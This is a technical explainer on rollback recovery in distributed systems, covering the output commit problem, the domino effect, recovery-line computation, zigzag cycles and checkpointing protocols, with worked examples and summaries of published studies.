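# The output commit problem and the domino effect in distributed rollback recovery

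## What rollback recovery restores and what it leaves standing

Rollback recovery lets a program continue after a failure without starting over. During normal operation, the program periodically saves a copy of its state, called a checkpoint. After a failure, it restarts from a checkpoint and loses only the work done since. The technique suits long-running programs, and *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems* (Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues, 2002) gives scientific computing and telecommunications as examples.

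Rollback is fairly simple for a single program that interacts with nothing outside itself. It is harder when several programs exchange messages, because rolling one back does not roll back the others. It is also harder when a program prints, makes a payment or otherwise changes something that no checkpoint contains.

### Processes, messages and crashes

The standard model of a distributed system has a fixed number of processes, which are components that run independently, each with its own state, and affect one another only by sending messages. Processes also exchange messages with the outside world, meaning everything the system can affect but cannot roll back, such as a printer, a bank or a person reading email. Some recovery protocols assume that the network delivers every message in the order sent, while others allow for lost, duplicated or reordered messages.

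Processes have no common clock, so they cannot all save their states at the same instant. *Distributed Snapshots* (Chandy and Lamport, 1985) compares recording their combined state to photographing a sky full of migrating birds that is too wide for one picture. Several photographers take pictures at slightly different moments, and the pictures must still fit together into a coherent scene.

The model also assumes that failures are fail-stop. Schlichting and Schneider (1983), in *Fail-Stop Processors*, describe a processor that halts on any internal failure, before the effects of the failure become visible. Schneider, in *Byzantine Generals in Action*, adds that other processors can detect the halt and can still read a set part of the halted processor's storage. A process that fails this way therefore loses its working memory and stops running, but it does not send false messages or corrupt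 the saved data.

Real machines do not always fail by simply stopping, as the fail-stop model assumes. In *Crash Recovery in a Distributed Data Storage System*, Lampson and Sturgis (1979) assumed that consistency checks would catch every processor malfunction and turn it into a crash before it could affect the disk or the network. They conceded that a reader might doubt that this was realistic. The same doubt applies to anything built on the fail-stop model. Lampson and Sturgis also allowed for repeated crashes during recovery, but Elnozahy and colleagues warn that some protocols cannot tolerate even one failure during recovery.

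Checkpoints must be kept in stable storage, which is storage that survives every failure the system is meant to tolerate. People often confuse it with a disk, but if only one process can fail at a time, the memory of another process is enough, as Elnozahy and colleagues point out. A local disk is enough for any number of temporary failures. If a machine may be lost for good, the checkpoints must be stored elsewhere, for instance in a file system that keeps copies on several other machines.

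A crash during a disk write can leave the page unreadable. Lampson and Sturgis solved this by keeping two copies of every page in places that a single accident should not damage together. The system writes the first copy and checks it by reading it back before writing the second. After a crash, it compares the two. If one copy is unreadable, the system restores it from the other. If both are readable but differ, the crash happened between the two writes, and the system may copy either over the other. The page ends up entirely old or entirely new. A process that saves its state this way always has a complete state to restart from.

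### Which saved states fit together

A checkpoint from every process is still not enough, because the checkpoints may contradict one another. Koo and Toueg (1986) give an example in *Checkpointing and Rollback-Recovery for Distributed Systems*, in which processes p and q manage a customer's accounts at two banks. Process p saves a checkpoint and then sends q a message that transfers money. Process q receives the message and saves its own checkpoint. Then p crashes and restarts from its checkpoint, which predates the transfer, so the customer now has the money at both banks. Rolling q back to its latest checkpoint does not help, because q saved it after the money arrived.

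Suppose the transfer is $100. There are four ways of combining a checkpoint of p with a checkpoint of q:

| Checkpoint of p | Checkpoint of q | Where the $100 is | Possible in a correct run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before sending | Before receiving | At p's bank | Yes |
| After sending | Before receiving | In the message | Yes |
| After sending | After receiving | At q's bank | Yes |
| Before sending | After receiving | At both banks | No |

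A consistent global state is a set of process states in which every message recorded as received is also recorded as sent. The last row is inconsistent because it records the arrival of a message that no process has sent, which cannot happen in a correct run. The second row is consistent because a message can be sent but not yet received. Such in-transit messages exist at almost any moment of a normal run.

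Chandy and Lamport express the consistency condition in terms of message counts. For a channel from a sender to a receiver, let *n* be the number of messages sent before the sender's state was recorded, and *m* the number received before the receiver's state was recorded. Consistency requires *n* ≥ *m*. If *n* > *m*, messages *m* + 1 through *n* are in transit. Koo and Toueg draw the same condition as a diagram, with a horizontal time line for each process, an arrow for each message, and a cut across all the lines where the states were saved. The cut is consistent if no arrow starts to its right and ends to its left.

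In-transit messages do not make a state inconsistent, but recovery may have to preserve them. If both banks restart from the second row, p has already sent the $100 and will not send it again, while q is still waiting for it. If the program relies on a network that never loses messages, recovery must keep the message and deliver it after the restart. If the network can lose messages, the program must already handle losses, and it can handle one caused by a crash in the same way.

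According to Elnozahy and colleagues, recovery can put the system in a state it was never in before, as long as a correct run could have reached that state and the state agrees with what the system has already exchanged with the outside world. The second requirement removes much of the freedom that the first gives the designer.

### What one restart does to everything else

If p returns to a moment before it sent a message, q must return to a moment before it received that message, even though nothing was wrong with q. Undoing one process's work because another was rolled back is called rollback propagation. q can restart only from a checkpoint it has, which may be much older than the message. Returning to that checkpoint may cancel messages q sent to a third process, which must then roll back too. At worst, the rollbacks continue to the beginning of the computation, which is called the "domino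 effect". *Looking Back on Recovery Blocks and Conversations* (Randell and Xu, 2025) traces the term to a 1975 paper.

Propagation restores consistency but loses work. It cannot restore consistency with the outside world, since a cash machine cannot take back the money it has dispensed and a printer cannot unprint a character. Elnozahy and colleagues treat the outside world as a special process that never fails, keeps no state, takes no part in recovery and cannot roll back. The rule about messages then applies to output too. Once the outside world has received a message, any state the sender might later return to must include sending it. The output commit problem is the need to ensure, before releasing an output, that the state that produced it will survive any later failure.

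Lowell, Chandra and Chen (2000), in *Exploring Failure Transparency and the Limits of Generic Recovery*, show how recovery can produce inconsistent output, using a program that tosses a coin. The program displays "heads", crashes, restarts from before the toss, and then displays "tails". Either answer alone would have been correct, but no correct run displays both. The restored process's internal state is sound, so the contradiction is visible only to someone who saw both answers. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) applies the same test to agents, programs in which a language model chooses the actions, by asking what a snapshot contains and which effects fall outside it.

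Input also needs care, because a process that restarts from an old checkpoint may need input it received after that checkpoint, and the outside world may not supply it again. A customer who typed in an amount, for example, may have left. The usual remedy is to write each input to stable storage before the program processes it. This takes time, as does delaying an output. Elnozahy and colleagues measure the effect of these precautions by how long a message waits on its way in or out and how much the program slows down.

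### Rolling back to carry on, and rolling back to do otherwise

A process may go back to a checkpoint because of a crash or because of a wrong decision. A crash interrupts a sound computation, so recovery ideally reproduces all the lost work exactly and then continues as before. After a wrong decision, the process may still be running, and its state is an accurate record of a mistake. Reproducing the lost work exactly would reproduce the mistake, so the process has to return to a point before it and then do something different.

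Classical protocols for message-passing systems were built for crashes. Koo and Toueg limit theirs to transient problems, which are unlikely to recur when the process restarts, and the survey by Elnozahy and colleagues covers only fail-stop failures. Randell's *System Structure for Software Fault Tolerance* (1975, reprinted 1978), which introduced the domino effect, aimed to handle leftover design errors in software as well as occasional hardware malfunctions. His recovery blocks check a result and, if the check fails, restore the earlier state and try an alternative piece of code. The programmer has to write the check and the alternatives, so the survey excludes recovery blocks, because it covers only methods that need no help from the program.

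The two aims can conflict. Lowell and colleagues distinguish stop failures, in which execution ceases, from propagation failures, in which a bug takes the program into a state that a correct run would not reach. The program may run for some time after such a bug, spreading bad data through its memory, to other processes and onto stable storage. To recover from stop failures, the system must save the result of every unpredictable event before anything visible follows from it. To recover from propagation failures, it must also lose enough state to avoid meeting the same fault again after the restart.

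In one example, an unpredictable event causes a program to overflow a buffer and overwrite a pointer (a stored memory address). The program crashes later, when it uses the pointer. A checkpoint saved after the overwrite preserves the damage. A checkpoint saved between the event and the overwrite is also useless if nothing else unpredictable happens before the crash, because the restarted program will repeat the same steps and crash again. Recovery can then avoid the crash only from a checkpoint saved before the event, and only if the event turns out differently the second time. The order in which messages arrive may well change, but a user's input probably will not.

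In measurements on a system that kept checkpoints in specially protected memory, protection against stop failures slowed several real applications by only 0 to 12 percent. But for more than 90 percent of application faults, and for 3 to 15 percent of operating-system faults, saving enough state to hide the failure made it impossible to discard enough state to recover from it. A scheme that works well against crashes can therefore be close to useless against a program's own errors, and frequent checkpoints may make those errors harder to recover from.

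Wrong decisions are even harder to recover from than the faults in that study. Lowell and colleagues assumed that a faulty program would detect the fault and stop before it produced incorrect output. A bad decision may not stop the program, so someone has to notice it and judge which saved state came before it. *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (2026) therefore separates restoring a state from deciding whether that state is still fit to use. The system in *AgentRewind* (2026) lets an agent choose a checkpoint and carry back a note of the hypotheses it has ruled out.

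Both kinds of rollback leave the designer with the same decisions, and their order matters because the early ones limit the later ones. The designer first works out which states the processes can return to, given the messages that have passed between them. This determines when the processes should save their states. Message logs can then bring a failed process forward from its last checkpoint, so the designer has to choose what to log, and that choice determines how soon an output is safe to release. A crash can still happen between an external effect and the recording of it, so the boundary with the outside world needs a separate rule. Testing comes last and has to include crashes at that boundary.

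## Finding a state to which every process can return

After a crash, recovery has to pick one checkpoint for each process so that the chosen checkpoints are consistent with one another. The most recent such set is called the recovery line. How far back it lies depends on when messages were sent and received relative to the checkpoints, and it can be much older than the latest checkpoints.

### A schedule that loses everything

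Processes A and B save their states independently. A saves at minutes 0, 20, 40 and 60, and B saves at minutes 0, 10, 30 and 50. A sends B a message at minutes 5, 25, 45 and 65. B sends A a message at minutes 15, 35 and 55. Every message takes two minutes to arrive. A crashes at minute 69.

Write A60 for the checkpoint that A saved at minute 60, and so on. A restarts from A60, which is only nine minutes old. However, A60 predates the message that A sent at minute 65, and B received that message at minute 67. B therefore has to go back to a checkpoint from before minute 67, and its latest is B50. This undoes the message B sent at minute 55, which A60 records as received, so A has to go back further too. The rollback continues as follows:

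| Process returns to | Message this undoes | Message arrived at | Receiver must return to |
|---|---|---|---|
| A60 | A to B, minute 65 | Minute 67 | B50 |
| B50 | B to A, minute 55 | Minute 57 | A40 |
| A40 | A to B, minute 45 | Minute 47 | B30 |
| B30 | B to A, minute 35 | Minute 37 | A20 |
| A20 | A to B, minute 25 | Minute 27 | B10 |
| B10 | B to A, minute 15 | Minute 17 | A0 |
| A0 | A to B, minute 5 | Minute 7 | B0 |

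Both processes return to minute 0 and lose 69 minutes of work each, although A had saved its state nine minutes before the crash. If the same pattern continued for ten hours, a crash could make each process lose all ten hours of work.

The loss depends heavily on small differences in timing. If A had crashed at minute 64, before sending its last message, B could have carried on and A would have lost four minutes. If B had crashed at minute 64 instead, its message from minute 55 would have started the same cascade, and the two processes would have lost 128 process-minutes. And if B had made its last save at minute 60 rather than minute 50, the processes would have lost only 18 process-minutes when A crashed at minute 69, because A60 and B60 are consistent. The two remedies for the domino effect are better timing of checkpoints and message logging.

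In a 1975 paper, Randell named the domino effect and proposed the "conversation" as a way to guard against it. Randell and Xu describe the conversation as a recovery strategy for interacting processes.

### Computing the recovery line

With many processes, nobody can trace the cascade by hand, so the processes keep records that let a program do it. In the method that Elnozahy and colleagues describe, each process numbers its checkpoints and attaches to every message its own identity and the number of its current checkpoint interval, the stretch of work between one checkpoint and the next. The receiver records both along with its own current interval, and saves this record with its next checkpoint.

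After a crash, the recovering process requests dependency records from all the others. Each process stops and replies with the records it has saved and any it has made since. The recovering process then computes the recovery line and broadcasts it. A process whose current state belongs to the line resumes, and every other process rolls back to its checkpoint on the line.

The computation uses a rollback-dependency graph. The graph has a node for every checkpoint and one for the state of each process at the time of the crash. Each node also stands for the interval of work that ends there. The edges follow two rules:

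- If process *i* sent a message in the interval that ends with its checkpoint *x*, and another process *j* received it in the interval that ends with its checkpoint *y*, an edge runs from *x* to *y*.
- An edge runs from each checkpoint to the next one of the same process.

An edge means that if recovery undoes the interval ending at the first node, it must also undo the interval ending at the second. The marking algorithm first marks the state in which each failed process crashed, then marks every node reachable from there along edges. The last unmarked node of each process belongs to the recovery line.

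In the example, let A69 and B69 be the states of the two processes at the crash. A sent its last message in the interval that ends with A69, and B received it in the interval that ends with B69, so an edge runs from A69 to B69. B sent its message of minute 55 in the interval that ends with B69, and A received it in the interval that ends with A60, so an edge runs from B69 to A60. The seven messages give seven edges, which form a single chain:

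A69 → B69 → A60 → B50 → A40 → B30 → A20 → B10

The algorithm marks A69 and follows the chain to its end. Only A0 and B0 remain unmarked, so they form the recovery line. If A crashes at minute 64, no edge leads out of its last state, because A has sent nothing since A60. The algorithm marks only that state, and the recovery line consists of A60 and B's current state.

Another version works on a "checkpoint graph", in which each message edge starts one checkpoint earlier, at the sender's last checkpoint before the message. The algorithm first removes the crashed state and selects the newest remaining state of each process. As long as one selected state is reachable from another, the algorithm replaces the reachable one with the previous checkpoint of the same process. In the example, it starts with A60 and B69 and makes seven replacements, in the same order as the rollbacks in the table. The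 two versions always produce the same recovery line.

Computing the recovery line takes little time. In *CheckMate*, Siachamis, Psarakis and colleagues (2024) ran the checkpoint-graph version of this computation in a stream-processing system, which computes continuously on incoming data, with up to 100 worker machines or processors. It took an insignificant part of the restart time, while fetching and preparing the messages to be replayed took much longer.

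### Checkpoints that no recovery can use

A60 was already useless when A crashed. It records the arrival of the message B sent at minute 55, but not the sending of A's message at minute 65, which reached B at minute 67. A state of B consistent with A60 must therefore come after B sent the first message and before it received the second. B saved no state between those two events.

Netzer and Xu (1995), in *Necessary and sufficient conditions for consistent global snapshots*, proved exactly when a checkpoint, or a set of checkpoints, can belong to a consistent global state. Their condition rests on the idea of a zigzag path. One checkpoint has a zigzag path to another if the second is a later checkpoint of the same process, or if a sequence of messages connects them in this way:

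- The process that saved the first checkpoint sends the first message after saving it.
- Whichever process receives a message sends the next message in the same checkpoint interval or a later one.
- The process that saved the second checkpoint receives the last message before saving it.

Zigzag paths are more general than chains of cause and effect. In a causal chain, a process must receive one message before it sends the next, but a zigzag path also allows it to send the next message first, provided that it saves no checkpoint between the sending and the receipt. The order within a checkpoint interval does not affect recovery, because a process that restarts from a checkpoint keeps or loses each interval as a whole.

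A zigzag cycle is a zigzag path that leads from a checkpoint back to itself. A set of checkpoints can belong to a consistent global state exactly when no zigzag path leads from any member of the set to any member, including the same one. A checkpoint on a zigzag cycle therefore fits with no set of checkpoints at all. In the example, two messages are enough to make a cycle through each of the six later checkpoints:

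| Checkpoint | Message sent after it | Arrival | Message the receiver had sent in the same interval | Arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B10 | B to A, minute 15 | 17 | A to B, minute 5 | 7 |
| A20 | A to B, minute 25 | 27 | B to A, minute 15 | 17 |
| B30 | B to A, minute 35 | 37 | A to B, minute 25 | 27 |
| A40 | A to B, minute 45 | 47 | B to A, minute 35 | 37 |
| B50 | B to A, minute 55 | 57 | A to B, minute 45 | 47 |
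| A60 | A to B, minute 65 | 67 | B to A, minute 55 | 57 |

In the last row, for instance, A's message reaches B at minute 67. Earlier in the same checkpoint interval, at minute 55, B sent a message that reached A at minute 57, before A saved A60. The path therefore returns to A60, where it began. A0 and B0 are not on any cycle, because neither process had received a message when it saved them.

Every cycle in the table closes seven minutes after the process saves the checkpoint. Until then, the checkpoint is consistent with the other process's current state, which is why a crash of A at minute 64 loses so little work. Once the cycle has closed, no later checkpoint can make the earlier one usable again. The time and storage used to save the earlier checkpoint are then wasted, at least if the system recovers from checkpoints alone.

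### Deleting old checkpoints

A process that takes checkpoints independently has to keep several of them, because the next recovery may need one older than the latest. To limit storage, the system has to find the checkpoints that are safe to delete.

The simplest rule is to compute the recovery line for the worst case, in which every process fails at once, and delete everything older than that line. No combination of failures can send a process back beyond it. In the example, however, the worst-case line is A0 and B0, so the rule deletes nothing. As long as the two processes continue their pattern, they must keep every checkpoint they save, even though nearly all of them are useless. Wang, Chung and colleagues (1995) pointed out in *Checkpoint space reclamation for uncoordinated checkpointing in message-passing systems* that the number of checkpoints kept under this rule can grow without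 limit.

A better rule is to keep only the checkpoints that some future recovery might use. Elnozahy and colleagues describe an algorithm that finds them. It first removes from the rollback-dependency graph every edge that leads into a process's current state. Then, for each process in turn, it marks only that process's current state, follows the remaining edges and records the resulting recovery line. For *N* processes this gives *N* lines, and the system can delete any saved checkpoint that lies on none of them.

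With *N* processes, at most *N*(*N* + 1)/2 checkpoints are useful, however long the program has run. That is 3 checkpoints for two processes and 55 for ten. The number of useful checkpoints can reach this limit.

The example reaches it just before the crash. Marking B69 spreads marks down the chain and leaves only A0 and B0 unmarked. Marking A69 affects no other checkpoint, because the algorithm has removed the edge from A69 to B69, so the resulting recovery line is A60 and B's current state. The system keeps A0, B0 and A60, and deletes the other five checkpoints.

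The system keeps A60 even though A60 already lies on a zigzag cycle. The algorithm removes edges that no process has yet saved to stable storage, and B has not yet saved its record of the message that closed the cycle. Once B saves its next checkpoint, the algorithm no longer removes that edge, and the system can delete A60 as well.

### How often rollback spreads in practice

The A and B schedule is deliberately unfavourable, and the theory does not establish how often real programs behave like it. The evidence is limited, and the two most detailed studies support different conclusions.

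Shin and Lee (1984), in *Evaluation of Error Recovery Blocks Used for Cooperating Processes*, used a probabilistic model in which each process saves its state, and each pair of processes exchanges messages, at random moments with a fixed average rate. For each process, the model records only whether its last action was a save or an exchange. The processes have formed a new recovery line when the last action of every process was a save. Shin and Lee calculated the time between successive recovery lines and treated it as an upper bound on how far a rollback goes.

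They simulated three processes that each saved their state once per unit of time on average, with each pair exchanging messages once per unit of time. A new recovery line formed every 2.6 units on average, and the processes saved a total of 7.5 states in that time. When the processes saved at unequal rates of 1.5, 1 and 0.5, the interval rose to 3.4 units and the number of saved states to 9.7, although the overall rate of saving was the same. Making some pairs exchange messages more often than others, with the total unchanged, had almost no effect.

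The problem gets much worse with more processes. With all rates set to one, the model's equations give a mean interval of 1 unit for two processes, 2.5 for three, 10.5 for four and 63 for five. Some of this growth comes from extra traffic, since each process in a group of five communicates with four others rather than one.

These figures are probably too pessimistic for groups of three or more. The model counts a recovery line only when every process has just saved, but a process may have exchanged messages with one partner since its last save and still have a checkpoint that is consistent with the others. Shin and Lee also chose exponential distributions mainly because other patterns would be extremely hard to analyse, and real programs often communicate in regular phases. However, the gaps between recovery lines vary widely around the average. Many are very short and others are much longer,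 and a crash at a random moment is more likely to fall in one of the long gaps.

Siachamis and colleagues measured a running system instead. They divided each query into operators, which are processing steps that pass records to one another, and let each operator save its state independently. The system logged messages so that it could redeliver any that were in transit across the recovery line. They ran four queries from NexMark, a benchmark that imitates an online auction, on 5 to 100 workers. Each run lasted 60 seconds, with a failure after 18 seconds.

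With 10 workers, the operators saved between 282 and 455 checkpoints per query, and recovery could not use 0 to 4 percent of them. With 50 workers, they saved between 1,437 and 2,399, of which 0 to 3 percent were unusable, and no run showed a domino effect.

The four NexMark queries were an easy test, however, because their data flows in one direction. If an operator rolls back, the operators downstream may have to roll back too, but no chain of messages leads back to the first one. Neither zigzag cycles nor a cascade like that of A and B can form in such a system.

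A fifth query computed which points in a changing network were reachable from given starting points. It fed its results back into an earlier step, so messages did travel in a loop. Siachamis and colleagues expected many unusable checkpoints but found only 1.4 percent, with both 5 and 10 workers, when a failure occurred at second 48. They concluded that the domino effect was improbable in their experiments but said it might still occur in extreme cases.

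One possible explanation is that each operator saved according to its worker's clock, though the experiments do not isolate this effect. If the workers saved at similar intervals, many of their checkpoints may have fallen close together without any coordination. The result also comes from a single looping query on at most 10 workers, with less than a minute of work to lose. It is encouraging for stream processing, but it provides little evidence about programs that run for days or whose processes save at very different times.

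Other papers raise the problem but don't establish how common it is. *Characterization of consistent global checkpoints in large-scale distributed systems* (1995) warned that the probability of a domino effect might no longer be negligible in large systems. In *Lazy Checkpoint Coordination for Bounding Rollback Propagation*, Wang and Fuchs (1993) evaluated a way to limit how far rollback spreads, using simulations of recovery based on the recorded communication of several parallel programs.

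Their method suggests how a designer can answer the question for a particular system. The designer records when each process sends or receives a message or saves its state during normal operation, then runs the marking algorithm as if each process had crashed at each moment. This shows what every possible single crash would lose, without causing one. For A and B, this test would have exposed the problem by minute 17, when B10 became useless.

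## Deciding when processes save their state

A and B lost all their work because they did not coordinate when they saved their checkpoints. In *A Domino-Effect Free Recovery Algorithm*, Briatico, Ciuffoletti and Simoncini distinguish recovery methods by when the system builds its recovery line. Under an unplanned policy, the system searches for a line only after a crash, and the domino effect can occur. Under a planned policy, the processes make sure that their checkpoints form a recovery line as they save them.

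In uncoordinated checkpointing, each process saves its state independently. In coordinated checkpointing, the processes save as a group. Communication-induced checkpointing falls between the two. Each process schedules its own saves, but an incoming message sometimes forces it to make an extra one.

### Each process for itself

The best argument for uncoordinated checkpointing is that each process can save when it holds little state, so there is less to write. A process that adds up an hour's sales can save just after issuing the total, when it no longer needs the individual records. Siachamis and colleagues point out that in stream processing, operators that keep no state need not save at all, and the others can each have their own interval. Uncoordinated checkpointing also means that no process has to wait for a slower one.

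Saving independently risks unbounded rollback and useless checkpoints, which take up storage. The advantage of letting each process save at a convenient moment may also be smaller than it sounds. In *An Analysis of Communication-Induced Checkpointing* (1999), Alvisi, Elnozahy and colleagues looked for such moments in four long-running scientific programs. Either the program was too complex to make the search worthwhile, or no moment was clearly better than another. Independent saves also slowed programs whose processes exchange results often. A process that is saving delivers its next result late and holds up the others, and soon afterwards another process saves and delays them again.

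Processes can save their states independently and still prevent rollback from spreading if each one saves immediately after every message it sends, with the send and the save as a single indivisible step. The sender's latest checkpoint then always records every message it has sent, so the latest checkpoints are consistent. Koo and Toueg consider the overhead too high for most systems, but they show that saving after only every second or third send allows the domino effect to return. They also show that saving every hour on the hour works only if the clocks agree perfectly, because a message sent just after the hour on the sender's clock may arrive just before the hour on the receiver's.

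### Stopping everyone for a joint checkpoint

The simplest coordinated method has two phases. Elnozahy and colleagues describe it as follows:

1. One process, the coordinator, saves its state and asks all the others to save.
2. Each process stops work, clears its channels of messages still on their way, saves a tentative checkpoint and reports back.
3. Once every process has reported, the coordinator tells them all to commit. Each process makes its tentative checkpoint permanent, deletes its previous one and resumes work.

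The tentative stage protects against a crash partway through checkpointing. If only some processes had replaced their old checkpoints, the system might have no consistent set. Koo and Toueg proved that no algorithm using only permanent checkpoints can withstand such failures unless processes save after every send. Each process therefore needs room for two checkpoints while making a new one, and for one at other times.

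In the A and B schedule, a joint checkpoint at minute 60 would have cut the loss from 138 process-minutes to 18. Recovery is also simple, because the processes don't have to search for a recovery line.

The drawback is that every process stops until the slowest one has saved its state. Output may also have to wait for the next joint checkpoint, a delay that matters for systems that often act on the outside world.

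### Recording a joint state while work continues

Without the pause, a message can make the checkpoint inconsistent. A process may save its state and then send a message that reaches another process before the request to save does. The receiver's checkpoint would then record receiving a message that the sender's checkpoint does not record sending.

Chandy and Lamport prevent this with markers, special messages that have no effect on the program itself. Any process can start by recording its own state. A process that has recorded its state sends a marker on each outgoing channel before it sends anything else there. A process that receives a marker follows one of two rules:

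- If it has not yet recorded its state, it does so before reading anything more from that channel, and records the channel as empty.
- If it has already recorded its state, it records as in transit all messages that arrived on that channel after its own recording and before the marker.

The method requires channels that deliver every message in the order it was sent. If a process sends a message after recording its state, the message arrives after the marker, when the receiver has already recorded its own state. Therefore, no process can record receiving a message that the sender has not recorded sending.

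Suppose A starts a snapshot at minute 54 and markers, like other messages, take two minutes to arrive. B receives the marker at minute 56, records its state and sends a marker back, which arrives at minute 58. The message B sent at minute 55 reaches A at minute 57. A records it as in transit because it arrived after A recorded its state and before B's marker arrived. The snapshot consists of A's state at minute 54, B's state at minute 56 and the one message in transit.

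The system may never have been in exactly this state, because A kept working between minutes 54 and 56. Chandy and Lamport proved that restarting from the snapshot is still safe. Nothing A did after recording its state could have influenced what B did before B recorded its own. Those steps could therefore have happened in a different order, in which the system would have passed through the recorded state and still ended up where it did.

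If channels can deliver messages out of order, a process can attach the marker to every message it sends after saving. Processes can also coordinate their saves using approximately synchronized clocks. In the version that Elnozahy and colleagues describe, each process saves at about the agreed time, then waits for a period equal to the largest possible clock difference plus the longest time needed to detect a failure. If clocks differ by at most 0.1 seconds and the system detects any failure within 2 seconds, the wait is 2.1 seconds. During the wait, each process either sends no messages or attaches its checkpoint number to every message it sends.

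According to Siachamis and colleagues, nearly all production stream processors that guarantee exactly-once processing use coordinated checkpoints, usually with a variant of the marker method. In this variant, an operator stops reading an input once a marker arrives on it, and saves its state when it has received markers on all its inputs. This leaves no in-transit messages to store, but one overloaded operator can delay everything downstream. The variant also fails if data travels in a loop, because an operator would wait for a marker that can arrive only after it has sent one itself. The original method avoids this deadlock because a process records its state when it receives its first marker.

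### Involving only the processes that matter

In a large system, a joint checkpoint may involve many processes that have not communicated with one another. Koo and Toueg reduce the number by using received messages to determine which processes must save. If process q has saved a tentative checkpoint that records receiving a message from process p, p must save too, unless p's last permanent checkpoint already records sending that message.

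Each process numbers its messages to apply this condition. When q asks p to save, q includes the number of the last message it received from p since q's previous checkpoint. Process p compares this with the number of the first message it sent q since p's previous checkpoint. If q's number is at least as high, p saves a tentative checkpoint and sends similar requests to the processes from which it has received messages.

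Suppose A and B last saved together at minute 40. A sent B a message at minute 45, and B sent A one at minute 55. By minute 60, A has received B's message, so if it starts a new checkpoint then, B must save too. If A starts at minute 56, before the message arrives, it can save alone. A's message does not require B to save, because B's old checkpoint does not record its arrival and the message therefore counts as in transit. The system must still be able to deliver it again after a crash.

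The initiator makes the checkpoints permanent only if every process it needs agrees, and a process that crashes before replying counts as refusing. Between its tentative checkpoint and the decision, a process may receive program messages but not send any. If the initiator crashes during this interval, the others have to wait. Koo and Toueg proved that the algorithm involves as few processes as possible. If any of the processes that checkpoint with the initiator kept their old checkpoints instead, the set would be inconsistent. However, when every process communicates with every other between checkpoints, all of them must take part.

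Even with consistent checkpoints, processes cannot safely roll back one at a time. Suppose p crashes and restarts while an old message from q is still on its way. p sends q a new message and then receives the old one. q then rolls back because of p's crash. This undoes the old message, so p has to roll back again, which undoes the new message. If q has already received it, q has to roll back again too. The two can continue like this forever without another crash. Koo and Toueg prevent this by making rollback a two-phase procedure as well, in which processes send no program messages until they have agreed. Only processes that received a message undone by the rollback have to join in.

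### Saving when a message requires it

Communication-induced checkpointing needs no separate requests or markers. *A distributed domino-effect free recovery algorithm* (1984), by Briatico and his co-authors, introduced what its abstract calls "dynamic" planning of recovery lines. The rule, as Alvisi and colleagues state it, uses one number per process, called an index, which starts at 0:

- A process raises its index by one whenever it saves on its own initiative.
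- It attaches its current index to every message it sends.
- If it receives a message with a higher index than its own, it adopts that index and saves a forced checkpoint before processing the message.

Checkpoints with the same index are always consistent. Before a process saves checkpoint 6, it has processed only messages with indexes of 5 or less, because a message with a higher index would have forced it to save the checkpoint before processing the message. Each sender sent its message before saving its own checkpoint 6, so that checkpoint records the message as sent.

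In the A and B schedule, the first message carries index 0 and has no effect. Each of the other six forces a save:

| Message | Index it carries | Receiver's index | Forced checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| B to A, minute 15 | 1 | 0 | A17 |
| A to B, minute 25 | 2 | 1 | B27 |
| B to A, minute 35 | 3 | 2 | A37 |
| A to B, minute 45 | 4 | 3 | B47 |
| B to A, minute 55 | 5 | 4 | A57 |
| A to B, minute 65 | 6 | 5 | B67 |

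When A crashes at minute 69, it returns to A60 and B returns to B67, both of which have index 6. A loses nine minutes of work and B loses two, a total of 11 process-minutes. This scheme takes 12 checkpoints, six ordinary and six forced. Joint checkpoints at minutes 20, 40 and 60 would take only six in all, but the crash would lose 18 process-minutes.

The forced saves occur at exactly the minutes when the zigzag cycles closed in the original schedule. Each cycle must be broken by a save in a different stretch of work, so any rule that keeps all six ordinary checkpoints usable needs at least six extra ones.

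Some planned saves are hardly worth making, though. A makes a forced save at minute 17 and a planned one at minute 20. Alvisi and colleagues tried skipping planned saves that came shortly after forced ones. With a limit of five minutes, A would skip all three of its planned saves, and B would no longer have to make any forced ones. The two processes would save six times instead of twelve, but the crash would send A back to minute 57 and B to minute 50, for a loss of 31 process-minutes.

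### Receiving before sending

An older rule, which needs no index, requires a process to do all its receiving before any of its sending in each checkpoint interval. If a message arrives after the process has sent something in that interval, the process saves its state before processing the message. Elnozahy and colleagues call this the MRS model, for mark, receive, send. In *State Restoration in Systems of Communicating Processes*, Russell (1980) defined "mark" as the operation for saving a state.

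The rule works because a zigzag cycle can form only if a process sends one message and then receives another in the same interval. If no process does this, every zigzag path is a chain of cause and effect, which cannot lead back to a time before it began.

For A and B, the rule forces the same six checkpoints as the index rule, but it forces many more when two processes take turns sending messages. Suppose both processes have just saved, and A then sends B ten requests, waiting for an answer each time. A has to save before reading each of the ten answers, and B before reading each request after the first, for a total of 19 forced checkpoints. The index rule forces at most one, because the two indexes are equal after the first exchange.

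### What the experiments found

Alvisi and colleagues ran four fluid-dynamics benchmark programs on four workstations under three communication-induced protocols. The first was the index rule. The second, HMNR, lets a process adopt a higher index without saving if this cannot create a zigzag cycle, and attaches more information to messages so that the process can tell. The third, BQC, forces a save as soon as a pattern of messages looks as if it might become a cycle. *A Rollback in the History of Communication-Induced Checkpointing* (Garcia, Vieira and Buzato, 2017) reports that HMNR was for many years the most efficient protocol of its kind, measured by forced checkpoints.

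Each process made its ordinary saves at random moments, on average every 360 seconds. The checkpoint counts below are averages per process, and the last column compares running times with and without checkpoints:

| Program | Ordinary | Forced, index rule | Forced, HMNR | Forced, BQC | Extra running time, index rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BT | 6 | 15 | 14 | 63 | 40% |
| CG | 5 | 11 | 12 | 24 | 11% |
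| LU | 4 | 10 | 10 | 34 | 13% |
| SP | 5 | 11 | 11 | 43 | 16% |

The processes made at least twice as many forced checkpoints as ordinary ones, so they had little freedom to choose when to save. With four processes in constant contact, one ordinary checkpoint can force the other three to save as well, which would explain most of the ratio. It would also explain why, in simulations of 4, 8 and 16 processes, the number of forced checkpoints per process rose almost in proportion to the number of processes. BQC did worst partly because several processes often saved to break the same suspected cycle. Skipping planned checkpoints helped. For BT under the index rule, a limit of 90 seconds reduced the total from 21 checkpoints per process to 10.

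The study also found a practical problem with letting processes continue working while a checkpoint is being written to disk, as they normally do. If a process sends a message and crashes before the write finishes, its checkpoint is lost, and the checkpoint that the message forced another process to take may be useless. The system can hold back messages until the write is complete, or accept the risk, as the study's implementation did.

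These results come from four similar programs, and the researchers stressed that they might not apply to others. The study also did not test coordinated checkpointing on the same programs. The survey by Elnozahy and colleagues bases its case for coordination on other measurements, in which coordinating the processes added almost no overhead compared with writing their states to storage. That comparison depends on hardware, and the survey describes machines from around 2000.

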